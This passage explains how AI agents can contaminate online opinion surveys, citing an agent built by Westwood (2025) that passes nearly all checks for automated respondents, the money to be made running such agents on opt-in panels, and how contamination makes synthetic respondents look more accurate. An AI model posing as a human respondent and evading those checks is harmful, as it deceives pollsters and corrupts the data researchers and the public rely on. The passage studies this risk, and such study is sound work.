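AI can also contaminate the human surveys that researchers use to check and correct models. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could complete online surveys and pass nearly all the usual checks for inattentive or automated respondents. A small number of such agents can change a close result: in a poll of 1,000 people split 52% to 48%, adding 41 agents that all choose the losing side would put that side ahead.

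Even people who don't care about a poll's result have a financial reason to use such agents. In Kennedy's example, someone with five opt-in survey accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, would earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 per survey, so cheating would earn them at most about $22 a month. They could still use AI to answer, but not on a large scale.

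Silver Bulletin describes the evidence as conflicting, both on how many AI agents are already taking surveys and on how well pollsters filter them out. Opt-in surveys do have serious problems. YouGov, for example, had to retract findings about young churchgoers, as the polling company Novus recounts in *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026). But people who click through surveys carelessly for the reward can also cause false results, so a retraction doesn't prove that AI was involved.

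Contaminated surveys would also make synthetic respondents seem more accurate than they are. Suppose a model overestimates support for a policy by 10 points, and a fifth of the respondents in the human survey used to check it are actually AI agents that answer as the model does. The measured error will be 8 points, so a pollster who subtracts it from the model's estimate will still publish a figure 2 points too high.
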